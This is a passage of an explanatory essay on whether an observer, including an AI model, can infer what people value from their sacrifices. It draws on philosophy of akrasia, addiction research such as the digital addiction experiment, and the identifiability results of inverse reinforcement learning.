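Tenenbaum doubts that Huck is akratic. Huck's musings suggest one judgement and his behaviour another, and it is not clear which should settle the matter. Perhaps he never really concludes that he should turn Jim in, and is only repeating what adults have told him. His words would then be worse evidence of his own judgement, but he would also not be an example of someone wisely defying it.

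More traditional philosophers accept that Emily is right to leave but criticise how she decided. In their view, she ignores her own conclusion about what her reasons support, and someone who makes a habit of that will not always be lucky enough to choose correctly.

Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, tries to keep Arpaly's insight without calling akrasia rational. He points out that nobody can use the insight as advice, since Emily can't sensibly decide to act against her own judgement. But if she repeatedly fails to commit herself to staying, she may reasonably stop trusting that judgement and give it up, so that her view matches her reluctance and she is consistent again. On this view, her behaviour is a reason to reconsider the question, but she still has to answer it herself.

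Another difficulty is that the same reasoning can attribute bad hidden values to people. An official might sincerely believe that he should hire the best applicant, but give the job to his nephew out of affection and feel guilty. Huck also sets aside a principle out of affection and feels guilty. If Huck's action reveals his true values, the official's action seems to reveal that he values family over fairness. An assistant that drew this conclusion would rank the official's relatives first when it shortlisted applicants for him.

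Arpaly can reply that she doesn't claim every impulse is wise. Huck responds to Jim's humanity, which really matters, while the nephew's family ties are no reason to give him the job. But anyone who draws that distinction relies on their own view of slavery and fair hiring, which a record of what the two said, did and gave up would not contain.

Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, raises a problem for anyone who tries to identify a person's real values from their conduct. Almost any action can be described as serving something the person cares about. An addict who hates his craving does not care about the drug, but an observer could always say that he cares about pleasure.

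Second, people can follow a norm for years without caring about what it requires. Rudy-Hiller gives the example of someone who has kept a strict kosher diet since childhood and suddenly realises that the rules mean nothing to her. She has turned down many meals, but those sacrifices were evidence of habit and upbringing. The carer may have stayed with her father for a similar reason, if she grew up believing that daughters look after their parents.

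Rudy-Hiller uses the philosopher Chandra Sripada's account of caring to separate it from habit. Someone who cares about a thing wants it for its own sake, tends to judge it favourably, tries to keep the desire alive if it fades, and feels glad when the thing does well and upset when it does badly. An observer can look for these signs separately from the sacrifice. Suppose the carer's brother took over for a month. If she rang every evening to ask how their father had slept, that would be evidence that she had stayed because she cared. If she never rang and dreaded going back, her two years with her father might be better evidence of what she thought a daughter had to do.

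## What the costs of addiction reveal

People give up savings, jobs, marriages and their health for drugs, drink and betting. An assistant that judged what people value by what they give up would conclude that these people value drugs, drink or betting most, perhaps above their children. Hanna Pickard (2026), a philosopher, defines addiction in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* as drug use that persists despite evident and severe costs, so that it counts profoundly against the person's own good. On this definition, an addicted person would be better off without the drug, so an assistant that ranked it first because of what the person gave up for it would always be wrong.

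The losses may still be evidence of something, such as a craving, a mistake or an unmet need. Researchers disagree about why people keep using drugs that harm them, and each explanation implies a different interpretation of the losses.

### Costs that depend on the person

The guitarist Keith Richards used several drugs a day and was at times physically dependent on heroin, but he said his only problem was with the police. In *Addiction is puzzling. Scientists are trying to understand why* (2026), a book extract, Pickard takes him to mean that, by his own values, the benefits of drugs, which he connected with his creativity, outweighed the downsides. He may have been right or in denial, and we can't tell which from a list of the drugs he took.

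The risks he ran also depended on his wealth, since he could afford the purest drugs and excellent doctors. A poorer man who loved heroin just as much would have run far greater risks to take it.

Withdrawal symptoms don't prove addiction either. A patient in severe long-term pain may be physically dependent on an opioid that lets her work, sleep and enjoy her family. Pickard would not call her addicted, even if she bought the same drug at the same dose on the street. If she paid a high price and risked arrest to get it, that would be good evidence of how much the drug helps her.

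### Costs that people don't see coming

*Pathways to the persistence of drug use despite its adverse consequences* (McNally, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues, 2023) describes three routes to persistent use. People may not connect the harm they suffer with the drug. They may also recognise the harm but give it too little weight, or give it proper weight and still fail to change what they do.

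In an experiment that McNally and colleagues describe, young adults chose repeatedly between two responses. Both sometimes earned a reward, but one also sometimes brought a punishment, and nobody told them which. Some people worked out which response was punished and switched to the other. Others valued the rewards and disliked the punishments just as much, but blamed the wrong thing and kept choosing the harmful response. When researchers explained the cause, some of these people changed their behaviour, but others persisted, especially if the punishments were rare.

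The harm from drugs is hard to learn about for similar reasons. One evening's use is unlikely to do noticeable damage, and serious damage often takes years to build up. Suppose a man gets $40 worth of enjoyment from an evening's cocaine. He pays $30 for it and counts another $5 for feeling ill the next day, so he thinks he gains $5. Each evening also carries a 1 in 2,000 chance that he will lose a job worth $30,000 to him, and he ignores this expected loss of $15.

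If he counted the risk of losing his job, the evening would cost $50 and he would stay off cocaine. After 2,000 evenings, or about five and a half years, there is a 63% chance that he has lost the job. An observer who assumed he knowingly accepted this risk would conclude that each evening was worth at least $50 to him, when it was worth $40.

This explanation fits the gambler less well, because he knows how his betting usually ends. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) points out that the American diagnostic manual recognises gambling disorder as an addiction, so theories developed for drugs may help explain his behaviour too.

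### Plans, mistakes and cravings

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 that addiction could be planned. In their model, people know that using something today will make them want it more tomorrow, and they take this into account when they decide whether to use it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, write the growth of a habit as

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *ρ*(*s*ₜ + *x*ₜ),

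where *x* is current use, *s* is the stock of habit from past use and *ρ* measures how much of it carries over to the next period. If *ρ* is a half, ten units of use today add five to tomorrow's stock and two and a half to the next day's. Because the planner has allowed for all this, the costs show what they would show for any other purchase. If the gambler is a planner, he expected betting to be worth at least what he thought it would cost him, including the stronger urge to bet later.

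Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel argued in 2004 that some drug use is a mistake. In their model, cues from the environment can push a person into a "hot" mode, in which he takes the drug regardless of what he would prefer. The rest of the time he is in a "cold" mode and chooses sensibly, knowing that a cue may set him off later. As in the earlier calculation with cravings, his sacrifices in the hot mode are no evidence of how much he values the drug. His efforts to avoid cues in the cold mode are more informative. Suppose the gambler takes a route home that is fifteen minutes longer to avoid passing the betting shop. This detour may be better evidence of what he wants than his losses on a Saturday, even though he gives up much less by taking it.

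Present bias can also produce large losses without any cue or disease. *Addiction and Choice* points out that many people procrastinate, overeat and skip exercise, and argues that self-defeating choices do not prove illness. If present bias explains the gambler's losses, those losses overstate what betting is worth to him.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting from liking. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system more responsive to cues, so the cues trigger a stronger urge to take the drug, while the pleasure it gives stays the same or declines. Suppose a drug at first gives a user 6 units of pleasure and he would give up 6 to get it. Years later he would give up 15, but the drug gives him only 3. The amount he would give up accurately measures his urge, but it is five times the pleasure he gets.

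McNally and colleagues describe experiments on mice that make this separation more plausible. The mice could press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, but pressing it also brought electric shocks. Some mice stopped pressing and others continued. Researchers could make a mouse that had stopped start again, or make one that had continued stop, by strengthening or weakening one connection in its brain. This changed how much pain the mice would accept, even though the lever delivered the same stimulation. It is still unclear whether the mice valued the stimulation differently or only responded to it differently.

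Even if a drug gives little pleasure, it may have other benefits. Someone may drink without enjoying it because it stops him shaking, or because it makes him less anxious in company. A measure of pleasure alone would miss these benefits.

### Needs that a drug meets badly

In Vox's *What would you do alone in a cage with nothing but cocaine?* (2026), Pickard asks readers to imagine being in the cage. Most people expect that they would take the cocaine because they would be isolated, bored and suffering, with no other source of relief. She thinks many addicted people live in circumstances like this, and that drugs often do something for them that nothing else available can.

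If so, how much someone will give up for something depends on what else is available. Suppose a widow drinks alone every evening. Drinking relieves 10 units of loneliness, and she would give up as much as 10 to have a drink. An evening with a friend would relieve 9. If a friend starts visiting, drinking relieves only 1 unit more than the visit does, so she would now give up at most 1 for it, even though she values company and relief as much as before.

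Suppose that each evening's drinking also does her 12 units of harm, most of which she overlooks. The drinking then leaves her 2 units worse off than if she had neither the drink nor the friend. Her willingness to give up 10 units shows how badly she needed relief, but not that drinking was a good way to get it. An assistant that concluded she valued wine might order more, whereas one that noticed her loneliness might help her find a choir.

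People may also need a sense of who they are. Pickard argues that some people see themselves as addicts, and that this identity gives them a community, a daily routine and a place in the world. Giving up the drug would threaten all of these. She cites an informal study by the psychologist Robert West, who asked smokers in the week they quit whether they saw themselves as smokers or ex-smokers. Half said ex-smokers, and half of those were still not smoking six months later. Everyone who had answered "smoker" had started again by then.

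The study shows an association, but the smokers chose their own labels. Those who called themselves ex-smokers may have been less dependent from the start or had better reasons for confidence. Pickard reports that West and his colleagues later found a similar association in large studies, though she still describes this research as preliminary.

Pickard's book describes people who use drugs to hurt themselves or to die. The usual calculation subtracts the damage from whatever a person gets out of the drug, but for these people the damage is part of what they want. When they accept more of it, they may be showing greater despair rather than greater love of the drug.

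### When something else is on offer

In *The Puzzle of Addiction*, Pickard reviews evidence that offering addicted people an alternative to drugs often makes a difference, which it would not if their desires were impossible to resist. In laboratory experiments, addicted people offered a choice between a drug and a small sum of money often take the money. Surveys suggest that most addicted people quit without treatment by their early thirties, as they take on jobs and children.

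Contingency management is a form of treatment that rewards people for abstaining. In a 1994 trial, the psychologist Stephen Higgins and his colleagues randomly assigned 40 adults dependent on cocaine to counselling alone or counselling with vouchers. For the first twelve weeks, the voucher group could earn credit for shop goods whenever a urine test showed no cocaine. Over 24 weeks, their longest continuous period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.0 in the other group. 75% of the voucher group completed treatment, compared with 40% of the other group.

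The trial was small, but Pickard reports growing evidence that such rewards improve on standard treatment. McNally and colleagues write that the rewards' success depends partly on how much the vouchers are worth and how soon people get them.

A modest voucher can persuade someone to give up a drug that is worth more to him than the voucher, if the drug's costs had already brought him close to abstaining. A man who gets $40 worth of enjoyment from cocaine and counts $35 of costs gains only $5 by using it, so a $10 voucher is enough to change his mind. An observer who knew what costs he counted could infer that the enjoyment was worth between $35 and $45 to him, because he used cocaine without the voucher and gave it up for $10.

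Animals respond to alternatives too. In early experiments, some rats kept alone with nothing but cocaine pressed a lever for it until they died. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the water. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats that had learned to take methamphetamine choose between the drug and a short time with another rat. The rats, including those with the most signs of addiction, strongly preferred company, but the preference weakened if the company was delayed or came with a shock.

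Venniro's result fits the example of the widow, whose willingness to pay for drink fell when a friend visited. It also suggests that an alternative must be easy to reach to compete with a drug. A rat needs only to press the other lever, but an isolated person may need months to make a friend. Experiments on rats also can't show whether a human user's identity or wish to hurt himself matters.

In Overthink's *Addiction with Hanna Pickard*, Pickard describes an alternative that relied on support from other people and cost almost nothing. She worked at a clinic where patients signed paper contracts to stop using drugs or alcohol. Other group members wrote messages of support on the contract, which the patient carried all week, and the patient could ring them for help. Pickard says this helped many patients, though not all, drawing on her experience as a clinician rather than a trial. She doubts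 that a piece of paper could cure a brain disease that compels people to use drugs.

Pickard takes this evidence to show that most addicted people can abstain in many ordinary situations, but notes that some don't respond to incentives and may be unable to abstain. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* defends the medical view and argues that seemingly compulsive use can exist alongside sensitivity to alternatives. McNally and colleagues report similar variation in laboratory animals, some of which keep taking a drug despite shocks while others stop. An assistant that knew only that someone had given up a great deal to use a drug could not tell whether he was unable to stop or lacked better alternatives.

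### The digital addiction experiment

People rarely make a conscious sacrifice when they spend hours scrolling through social media, but researchers can measure those hours precisely and pay people to change them. In spring 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. An app on the participants' phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

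The researchers randomly chose a quarter of the participants to receive a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They told these participants about the bonus three weeks before it began. Separately, they gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. The tool was optional, and any change to a limit took effect the next day.

The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it was available. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received it still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes a day less. One would expect this if current use builds a habit.

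The advance notice tested Becker and Murphy's account. Someone who planned ahead would have started to cut down as soon as they heard about the bonus, because a weaker habit would make the bonus easier to earn. But participants reduced their use in advance by only 12% of what the theory predicts, and perhaps not at all. They correctly predicted that the effect of the bonus would last, so they seem to have understood that habits form but not acted on that understanding. This counts against the idea that they fully planned their use, at least for apps.

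The limits cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Of those who had the tool, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Allcott and colleagues think this is better evidence of a wish for self-control than a one-off choice of gym contract, because people set their limits repeatedly and those who used the limits more also reported more signs of addiction.

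Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. They could not observe this figure directly, so they calculated it from a model. Let *u*(*x*) be what *x* minutes of use are worth to someone by the standard they apply in advance. When the time comes, they choose as if the minutes were worth

*u*(*x*) + *γx*,

where *γ* is the temptation that each minute adds. Any use that disappears when *γ* is set to zero is due to self-control problems.

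The experiment gives a first estimate of that use. If the limits removed all temptation and people formed no habit, temptation would account for the 22 minutes that the limits cut. But people who use an app more today want it more later. Suppose each extra minute of regular use adds another 0.54 of a minute through habit, a figure chosen here to match the researchers' result. The first 22 minutes then add 12 more, those 12 add between 6 and 7, and so on, until the total reaches 48 minutes.

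The total depends on the strength of the habit. If each minute added 0.4 of a minute, the total would be about 37 minutes, and if it added 0.65, about 63. The total also depends on how much temptation the limits are assumed to remove, and would double to about 96 minutes if they removed only half. Allcott and colleagues call their assumption conservative for this reason, and most of the alternatives they tried gave larger effects. They also assume a straight-line relationship between temptation and use, and ignore how one person's posts draw in others.

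The participants volunteered and were not typical of American adults. The surveys also guided them through setting limits that matched the use they called ideal, and the researchers expect the tool would have had less effect without this guidance.

The 31% also depends on treating people's earlier plans as the right standard. It measures how much more people use than they would have chosen in advance, so if someone's plan was too strict, some of the extra minutes may have been good for them. Survey answers provide a partial check. The bonus slightly improved people's reports of their wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better, but it had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

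Most of the estimated use would remain without temptation, and people can overuse something that is still valuable to them. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform benefits American users by $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

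An assistant could not correct for temptation by discounting everyone's hours by 31%. Self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Two people who both spend three hours a day online may therefore differ in whether they want to change that.

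### Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a similar contrast in 1971 to argue that people's desires about their own desires are part of what matters about them. He imagined an addict who hates his addiction. This man wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he can never resist the craving. Another addict is just as unable to resist, but he is happy with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would do whatever he could to restore it.

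Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for a wish that a particular desire move one to act. The unwilling addict takes the drug against his second-order volition, and the willing addict takes it in accordance with his. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", who may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them moves him to act.

Suppose the willing and unwilling addicts each spend $300 a week on heroin and have each lost a job and a marriage because of it. Any calculation that uses only what they took and what they gave up will give the same result for both, however long the record. An observer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as the unwilling addict paying for a commitment device or deleting his dealer's number when the craving is weak, or the willing addict ordering extra before a holiday.

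An observer could also ask addicted people whether they take the drug willingly, but neither answer is fully reliable. *Pleasure and Addiction* reports an argument by the philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu that stigma encourages addicted people to describe themselves as helpless, because admitting that they enjoy the drug is the worst thing they could say. Some who sound unwilling may therefore be willing. Pickard points out that others are in denial about the harm, or about how much they care about what they are losing, so some who sound willing may not be.

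Frankfurt's critics also doubt that a second-order desire deserves special authority. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that it is still only a desire, and that a person may care no more about it than about the desire it concerns. The unwilling addict might wish to be rid of his craving only because his mother disapproves. Watson thought a person's values, or what they judge worth having, were a better guide to which desires they endorse.

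The case of Jake, a patient of the doctor Gabor Maté, shows that values may not settle the question either. Jake said that for fifteen years he had cared more about drugs than about the people he loved, and that he didn't know who he would be without cocaine. His sacrifices were consistent with what he said. Pickard doesn't think he is in denial, since he knows what he values now, but she thinks that he ought to value something else for his own sake.

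Pickard's reason is that a person's own idea of a good life partly determines what is good for them, but they can still be wrong. It is easier to accept that Jake could be wrong because he said he had once lived a regular life but no longer knew how to go back. If he can't picture the alternative, he hasn't made an informed comparison, so his attachment to cocaine is not reflective endorsement. Pickard would talk to him about his values and help him gradually try a different life. If he came to know that life well and still preferred cocaine, it would be much harder to say that he was mistaken by his own standards.

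The gambler may be closer to the unwilling addict, since he often says he wants to stop, but a willing addict could have lost the same $40,000. If his assistant had offered on a quiet Tuesday to block betting apps for a month, it would have learned more from his answer than from watching him lose money on another Saturday, especially if he had kept the block in place through the weekend.

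## Whether a learner can tell a sacrifice from a mistake

The gambler may have accepted his losses for the sake of something he values, or he may have repeated the same mistake for eighteen months. To tell which, an assistant has to infer both what he values and how he turns those values into choices, but it can observe only the choices. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether any amount of the available evidence could single out one account of a person's values.

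### Opposite values, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. They describe a person as a reward function, *R*, combined with a planner, *p*. The planner turns the reward function's scores into actions, and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. Together they produce a policy, *π*, which lists what the person does in each situation:

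*p*(*R*) = *π*.

The proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy. In the gambler's case, the assistant would know what he would do on any Saturday, after a win or a loss, and if someone offered to block his betting apps. It could predict him perfectly, so it would learn nothing by watching him for longer. But it still couldn't work out *R*. Suppose that keeping his money has a value of 0. At least three explanations fit:

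| Explanation | Value of a bet to him | How he chooses | What he does on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5 | Takes the option he values most | Bets |
| Anti-rational | −5 | Takes the option he values least | Bets |
| Indifferent to reward | Any number | Bets on Saturdays whatever he values | Bets |

The second explanation reverses both his values and his way of choosing, and the two changes cancel out. In the third, the planner ignores the reward function, so every reward function fits his behaviour. So for any values, some planner would make him behave exactly as he does.

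What he says on Sundays doesn't help, because speaking is an action too. An observer can keep the rational explanation by adding that he likes betting on Saturdays and likes saying on Sundays that he wants to stop. In general, an observer can give a score of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A planner that always takes the highest immediate score will then reproduce everything the person does.

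These explanations call for opposite kinds of help. Moving the gambler's last $600 into his betting account would be right if the first explanation is true and wrong if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the gambler's behaviour would make it fall short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

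### Why preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help

The anti-rational gambler seems absurdly contrived, and scientists normally prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward function. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour alone.
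2. The contrived explanations add very little to that program. "He does all this whatever he values" takes about one more line.
3. The contrived explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.

A learner could not reliably pick out the true explanation by its simplicity, even if it were the most compact way to generate the behaviour. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the gambler's actions does contain his hopes for a flat, his love of football and his weakness on Saturdays. A programmer could write a slightly longer program that runs this one, copies the actions it produces and labels them as the habits of a man who values nothing. By adding only two minus signs, the programmer could also turn the true explanation into one in which the gambler's values are reversed and he acts against them.

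Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the true explanation is probably longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation, but simplicity fails as a test even if the conjecture is wrong.

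The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true explanation was very short, but only if they already knew that explanation. It also doesn't help to penalise slow programs, or to look for the simplest reward function or the simplest planner separately. A man who values nothing has the simplest possible reward function, and a man who always takes the highest score has a very simple planner.

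The earlier calculation about the online game avoided this problem by assuming that cravings occurred 30% of the time and always pushed towards playing. Without some such assumption about how a person chooses, an observer can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

A more constructive approach is to list common ways people go wrong and infer which of them apply. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that considers many possible people who differ in what they like, what they believe, how erratically they choose and how heavily they discount delayed rewards. The model calculates how likely each would be to act as the observed person did, and so infers that person's preferences, false beliefs and inconsistency over time together.

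In one example, a woman called Alice is walking to lunch and can choose between a vegetarian café and two identical doughnut shops. She ignores the nearer doughnut shop and sets off for the café by the shortest route, but this takes her past the other doughnut shop, and she goes in. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had simply wanted the café, she would have kept walking.

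Temptation can explain her route. Suppose the café is worth 9 to her and a doughnut 6, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to it. At the start, the café is 11 steps away and the nearer doughnut shop is 9, so the café is worth 0.75 to her and the doughnut 0.6, and she heads for the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café one step further on is worth 4.5.

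Beth has the same preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a 12-step route that avoids the second shop. The café is still worth 0.69 to her at the start, more than the 0.6 for the nearer doughnut shop. She makes a small sacrifice to keep to her plan, like the gambler who takes a longer walk home to avoid the betting shop.

The model infers from Alice's route that she either chooses very erratically or prefers the café and gave in to temptation. In the second case, she can't prefer the café by much, or she would have resisted.

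Evans and colleagues then gave the model three walks by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by taking Beth's detour. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people who saw the same walks also thought so. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly divided. Still, neither the full model nor the group relied only on how often the person ate each food.

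People's explanations also depended on whether they had seen the walker's earlier choices. In another experiment, 120 people first saw the walker go to the café twice, then rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of a new walk. Another 71 people saw only a single walk, and they rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. One person, for example, suggested that the walker hadn't known about the closer doughnut shop. The model's rankings were broadly similar.

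These results show that the model can reproduce ordinary judgements about other people, but they don't show that those judgements are right. The walker was a figure on a grid and had no real preference to check the judgements against. Evans and colleagues say that future work needs some standard other than human judgement.

The model also doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because its list of possible people leaves out an anti-rational Alice and includes only people who pursue what they value, apart from a few familiar failings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this kind of work also assumes a person's way of choosing stays the same over time. The gambler's may have changed during eighteen months of betting.

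### When the observer already knows the bias

Even an observer who knew exactly how someone discounts the future might not be able to infer what is best for them. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people who don't discount exponentially. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each extra period of delay. This is the only kind of discounting that never causes a person to reverse a plan.

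Their example is a person who can buy a gym membership, exercise and enjoy the benefits later. Call her Ana, and compare her with Bea, an invented second customer who likes owning a membership card but gets nothing from exercise:

| | Buying the membership | Exercising | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Bea | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Both give full weight to what happens now, half weight to the next step and a third to the one after. When Ana is deciding whether to buy, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 to her, more than the 0 she would get from going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and she would rather go home. Buying is also worth 1 to Bea, because she likes the card and plans to skip the exercise. Exercising is worth −1 to her, as it is to Ana.

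If both follow the logistic choice rule, each buys a membership 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time, so an observer at this gym could never tell them apart. Yet if every step counted equally, Ana would gain 14 by exercising and Bea would lose 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is very common. In nearly all situations that always come to an end, two people can behave identically even though different policies would be best for them under consistent discounting. Unlimited data wouldn't help. An observer who ruled Bea out because hardly anyone buys a gym membership for the card would be relying on an assumption about what people value, which the observer can't learn from the two women's visits.

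"Best" can also mean more than one thing for Ana. She could stick to her original plan and exercise, or foresee that she won't and save her money. Skalse and Abate find no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another once preferences change over time.

### Changing the setting

Behaviour doesn't fully reveal the values of perfectly rational people either. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an observer can identify their reward function only up to an amount that depends on the situation. For example, adding a bonus for arriving at the gym and subtracting it, adjusted for the delay, when the person leaves wouldn't change which choices are best.

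*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews how economists and computer scientists deal with this problem. A reward function that scores each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it always fits past behaviour perfectly, but it may predict the wrong behaviour when circumstances change.

Changed circumstances can also provide evidence. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can identify a rational person's rewards, except for a constant, by watching them in two sufficiently different environments. If the gym closed for repairs but kept selling memberships, Ana would mostly stop buying them and Bea would mostly continue. The observer would have to assume that each woman's values and way of choosing stayed the same. Watching people in new environments doesn't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because their observer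 already knows what the person would do in every setting.

Inferring preferences from behaviour can be useful in practice despite this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Drivers usually know where they want to go and gain little by taking a bad route, so we can reasonably assume that their choices roughly reflect their preferences, but that assumption is much weaker for the gambler.

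### Learning the biases from data

Researchers could try to have a system discover biases instead of listing them in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated agents moving around grids, some of which were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. They trained a neural network to infer both how each kind of agent planned and what it was trying to reach.

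To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar tasks. They also either started the network with a nearly rational planner or gave it the agent's goals on some of the tasks. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

| What the method assumed about the agent | Average share of reward |
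|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Rational apart from random noise | 80% |
| Nearly rational, with biases to learn | 86% |
| Biases to learn, with some goals known | 90% |
| Biases to learn, without a rational starting point | 3% |

The method in the last row learned almost nothing about the agents' goals but predicted their actions well. For a perfectly rational agent on new grids, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the same method with a rational starting point. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee that a system has learned what someone values.

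Shah and colleagues considered their results mixed because the neural network planned poorly. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planner recovered 98% of the available reward and the learned planners recovered about 87%, a loss that outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The study also used no human data.

Seven years later, Rawat and Rust still find relatively little work on inferring the values of people who aren't fully rational. One study they describe avoided the main difficulty by treating the goal as known. Researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win, used their serves to infer their beliefs about which serves work, and concluded that some of those beliefs were distorted. A learner can't use this method on the gambler, whose goal is in doubt.

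Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved another limit in *From Observation to Intervention*. They model a user who tries several options and learns from the results but may misperceive them, while an observer sees only the choices. If the misperception is constant, there is always another world in which an unbiased user would behave identically. Suppose the gambler's bets win 30% of the time, but he experiences half his losses as wins because they were close. To him, the bets seem to win 65% of the time (30% plus half of 70%). An unbiased gambler whose bets really won 65% of the time would make the same choices.

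In simulations, machine learning classifiers that saw only the choices did no better than chance at telling such users apart. An observer who also saw the results could, so the gambler's assistant should look at his bank balance as well as his bets. But even evidence that he treats near misses as wins wouldn't show whether he was making an error or paying for a thrill.

Biechy and colleagues had more success detecting confirmation bias, in which a user discounts bad results more heavily the more confident he is. In their simulations, the observer made an option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave it up while biased ones kept choosing it, and 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell most of them apart. The same test can miss constant misperceptions. The researchers consider even 16 failures too disruptive for real users. They would prohibit fabricated outcomes and allow tests only in low-stakes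 settings, with consent and verifiable evidence.

### The assumptions behind further evidence

An assistant can look beyond the gambler's losses, but each further kind of evidence requires an assumption:

| Evidence | What might suggest a mistake | What the assistant has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | He says he wants to stop | He knows what he wants and is being candid |
| Commitment | He pays to block betting apps | He judges better when he pays for the block than when he bets |
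| Regret | He wishes he hadn't placed the bet | He regrets the decision and not just the result |
| Changed settings | He bets less when friends invite him out | His values stay the same when his options change |
| Reasoning | He expected to win the money back | The assistant can tell his beliefs from his hopes |

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the last row with a poker player who has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat it, but her opponent has been playing with great confidence. She will call his bet if she wants the money and goes by the odds. She will also call if she wants to flatter him by letting him win and takes his confidence to mean that he has the winning cards. If she then loses, she has misjudged his hand in the first case and given him the money on purpose in the second.

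A card player's reasoning could reveal whether she made a sacrifice or a mistake, if the observer knew which of her thoughts were estimates and which were wishes. In real life, we would probably watch how she played when she knew her opponent's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting people this way requires many assumptions about them.

Several kinds of evidence together are more convincing than one, because a contrived explanation has to account for them all. Such an explanation is always possible, though. For example, a determined sceptic could insist that the gambler enjoys betting, paying to be stopped, and feeling sorry afterwards.

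### What makes a choice a mistake

To call a bet a mistake is to say that the gambler should have done something else, given what he values. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They call such premises normative assumptions. People often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally, so they must share such assumptions.

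Suppose two observers know everything the gambler has done, said and felt. The first counts the excitement of a Saturday bet as part of what is good for him, and the second counts it as a temptation that gets in the way of it. They disagree about which of his reactions should count, but they predict the same bets and regrets, so no further observation would change either observer's mind.

The gambler could settle the question himself, but Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this is so simple. People's judgements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. In an experiment on choices between gambles, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. These effects are a good reason not to rely on a single answer. They are a weaker reason to reject an answer that the gambler keeps giving after hearing the arguments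 on both sides, though relying on that answer is also a normative assumption.

Some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than others. Hardly anyone would deny that people usually pursue what they value with at least moderate success, and that is enough to rule out the idea that the gambler is anti-rational. But to judge whether the excitement was worth $40,000 to him, an assistant needs a more debatable assumption, such as that he judges better on a quiet day than during a match. If its designers state that assumption openly, the assistant can at least ask him whether he agrees with it.

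## When an inference from behaviour may override what a person endorses

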